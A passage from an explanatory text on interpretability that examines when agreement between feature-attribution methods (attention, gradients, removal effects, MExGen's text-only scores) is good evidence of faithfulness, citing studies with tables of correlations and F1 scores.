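The two methods should be as different as possible. Deleting a word and masking it are too similar for their agreement to be strong evidence, because both measure how the same model reacts to incomplete text. A better second method might use clues we planted in the training data. The two questions we ask the model should also depend on different words. If we asked whether a film review was positive and whether the reviewer would recommend the film, largely the same words would matter for both, so a high correlation between the two sets of scores would be correct.

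Few studies include this kind of check, but Chlenski and colleagues ran a similar one. They measured how well models agreed about the answer at each layer, then repeated the measurement with arbitrary pairs of words, such as "fun" and "new", in place of the two possible answers. In the second half of the network, agreement rose for the real answer but fell for the arbitrary words, so the models weren't just becoming more alike in every respect.

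They also estimated what low and high agreement would look like for scores based on removing a sentence. Shuffled scores still gave an *r*² of 0.175, and repeated measurements gave at least 0.913. The median between different models was 0.45, well above the first figure but far below the second. A reader who compared 0.45 with 0 and 1 instead might think the models agreed more than they did.

### When consistent scores were poor guides

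Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT classifiers on reviews of one kind, such as films, and applied them to another, such as restaurants. For each attribution method, they compared the word ranking from a classifier trained on the same kind of review with the ranking from one trained on a different kind. They assumed that if a method gave similar rankings for both, the words it chose would also be useful in the new setting.

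To test this, they kept only the top-scored words and trained a new classifier on them, a procedure called FRESH. The table shows some of the resulting F1 scores, where 100 is perfect. Scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient.

| Training reviews → test reviews | Full text | Scaled attention | DeepLIFT | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
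| Long film → long film | 91.1 | 87.9 | 87.2 | 59.8 | 59.7 |
| Long film → restaurant | 91.0 | 87.8 | 79.4 | 69.0 | 69.1 |
| Short film → restaurant | 87.9 | 88.1 | 75.4 | 59.6 | 63.9 |
| Restaurant → short film | 86.8 | 59.3 | 67.2 | 67.7 | 69.3 |

Gradient times input and integrated gradients produced rankings that were strongly correlated between classifiers, but they usually gave the worst results. Scaled attention and DeepLIFT usually gave the best results, although their rankings had low correlations between classifiers. The last row is an exception to this pattern.

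The classifiers had learned from different reviews, so a faithful method might well rank words differently for each classifier. If a method ranks words the same way for both, its rankings may reflect something the classifiers share, such as the text or the original BERT model both started from. Random scores would have the lowest correlations of all, so Chrysostomou and Aletras go too far when they conclude that low correlations show less dependence on misleading patterns in the training data.

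The results also depend on how the words were selected. Keeping one continuous stretch of text instead of separate words raised the score for gradient times input from 70.5 to 81.8 on restaurant reviews, though scaled attention still scored higher, at 91.8. The paper reports larger improvements for integrated gradients, but those figures repeatedly match another method's exactly, including the standard deviations, so they may be copying errors.

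The study by Chlenski and colleagues gives a clearer example. Many companies don't let outsiders examine their models, so researchers study an open model as a surrogate and hope that the findings carry over. A surrogate is useful for this only if it resembles the target in the respect that matters. The researchers tested this resemblance with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They compared attention weights among the open models, and also removed sentences from the prompt to see how the log-odds of the answer changed. These are the median results among five open models:

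| Compared between two models | *r*² |
|---|---|
| Average attention to each sentence | 0.90 |
| Effect of removing each sentence | 0.40 |
| One model's attention and the other's removal effects | 0.005 |

The sentences that affected the answer often differed between models, although attention alone would suggest that the models process the passages in nearly the same way. Attention was almost useless for predicting those effects. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, the median *r*² for removal effects across all eleven models fell from 0.45 to 0.17.

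The last figure in the table may exaggerate the failure of attention. Attention weights are never negative, while removing a sentence can move the log-odds in either direction. If the model attends strongly to two sentences that support opposite answers, their effects will have opposite signs. This mismatch in sign doesn't affect the contrast between the first two rows, which compare each measure with itself.

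Attention doesn't give a single measure of importance in these results. The researchers combined the weights from different layers in several ways, including a simple average and rollout, which tracks how attention passes information from layer to layer. Each of these two measures gave similar results across models, with a median *r*² of 0.90 for the average and 0.86 for rollout. Yet within a model the two were almost unrelated, with an *r*² of at most 0.054. They can't both be good measures of the same kind of importance, even though each is consistent across models.

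Removal effects gave more useful information about when to trust a surrogate. The researchers used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage most affected GPT-4o's answer. On the third of prompts where one sentence gave Qwen's answer the strongest support, Qwen's choice was right 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. On the first group, picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have been right 63% of the time, and guessing 29%. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help identify when it was a good surrogate. All of these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, and the study left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their log probabilities aren't available.

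### Checking an approximation

Agreement is good evidence when one score is meant to approximate another and we can compute both, because the score being approximated is the known answer. For example, Zhao and colleagues compared their fast estimates of necessity and sufficiency with the exact scores.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a framework that scores parts of a document by their importance to a model's summary or answer. It first scores whole sentences by removing some of them and measuring how the output changes. It then splits only the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words and scores those, which reduces the number of model runs needed for long documents.

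If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen measures how much shortening the document changes the average log probability of the original output. If the model returns only text, MExGen has it write a new output from the shortened document and measures how similar that output is to the original. The researchers tried five similarity measures, including BERTScore, which compares the two texts using BERT's representations of their words.

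To find out how well the text-only scores approximate the log-probability scores, they computed both for models whose probabilities they could see. These are the ranges of Spearman's rho, averaged over documents:

| Task and model | Text-only scores with log-probability scores | Text-only scores with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DistilBART | 0.43–0.58 | 0.68–0.95 |
| Question answering, Flan-T5-Large | 0.44–0.47 | 0.77–0.89 |

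If the researchers had compared the text-only scores only with one another, the high correlations would have suggested that any of them could be used. But those scores share another cause of agreement, because they all compare the same rewritten outputs with the same original. The comparison with log probability shows that they approximate it only moderately well. It also helps in choosing between them, since BERTScore and a similar measure came closest for summaries, at 0.58.

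A moderate approximation may be enough to find the most important passages. Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the top-scored parts of each document and measured the fall in log probability. MExGen with BERTScore did better on this test than PartitionSHAP, which computes its scores from log probabilities. A rho of 0.58 is less reassuring for someone who needs the full ranking.

The result must also hold for the model whose probabilities are hidden. DistilBART has 306 million parameters, far fewer than any leading model, so the check is worth repeating on a larger open model. The check also shows only that one score approximates another, not that a change in log probability is the right kind of importance.

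Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked 88 machine-learning practitioners which explanations seemed more faithful. Of these, 57% chose BERTScore and 35% chose log probability. The researchers infer that text-only access may sometimes involve no loss. But they acknowledge that the study measures how people perceive the explanations, not necessarily how faithful the explanations are. The result gives no reason to prefer BERTScore when log probabilities are available and we want to know what affected the output.

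### What disagreement shows

People who use these methods often see them disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either resolved disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve them.

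Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, argue that a trained model can have only one importance ranking for a given decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. This is true only if both methods are meant to measure the same thing. Leave-one-out and Shapley values, for instance, can both be correct when they give the word "dull" different scores. Sarpong and Commey call the question of which method is right "usually ill-posed" because methods differ in choices such as what they compare the input with.

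For example, suppose a bank's model adds 0.1 to an applicant's logit for every £1,000 of income and 0.5 for every year of employment. An applicant earns £50,000 and has worked for six years. We can compare this person with an average applicant or with a typical successful one:

| Compared with | Their income and employment | Contribution of income | Contribution of employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | £48,000, 2 years | 0.2 | 2.0 |
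| Successful applicant | £60,000, 5 years | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Employment has the larger effect in the first comparison, but income has the larger effect in the second, where its sign also changes. The first comparison explains why the applicant scored above average, and the second shows that income is lowering the applicant's score.

When two methods are meant to produce the same ranking, low agreement between them means that at least one is mediocre, but we can't tell which. By the limit for Kendall's tau, two methods with an average tau of 0.11 between them can't both have an average tau above 0.56 with the true ranking. Even when agreement is high, both methods could be bad.

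Rank correlation can also make a small disagreement look large. Jukić and colleagues give this invented example:

| Method | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

Both methods give "great" by far the highest score. But they rank the other six words in opposite orders, so they disagree on 15 of the 21 pairs and tau is −0.43. Pearson's correlation is still 0.99 because the order of the low-scoring words barely affects it. Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson for this reason. It would be the wrong choice if we cared about the order of the less important words, since one very large score can hide any disagreement among the rest.

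On real data, Pearson's correlation was consistently higher than tau but often still low. For DeepLIFT and integrated gradients on DistilBERT, tau was 0.10 to 0.13 on four datasets, and Pearson's correlation was 0.20 to 0.27. Small differences in unimportant words therefore explain only part of the disagreement.

Krishna and colleagues' interviewees mostly cared about the top five to ten features, so the paper proposes measuring the share of the top *k* features that two methods have in common. The result depends on *k*. In the *Rashomon* example, the methods agree completely on the top word but share only one of their top three. All but one of the 25 interviewees thought that scores from different methods weren't directly comparable, which is a reason to compare sets or orders of features instead of the scores themselves.

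Interviewees did care whether a feature counted for or against an outcome. One described a loan denial where one explanation showed the bankruptcy counting towards the denial and another showed it counting against. The two methods may have used different comparisons, or one may have been wrong. To learn whether the bankruptcy made this applicant's denial more likely, the interviewee could have changed that entry, run the model again and checked whether the probability of denial fell.
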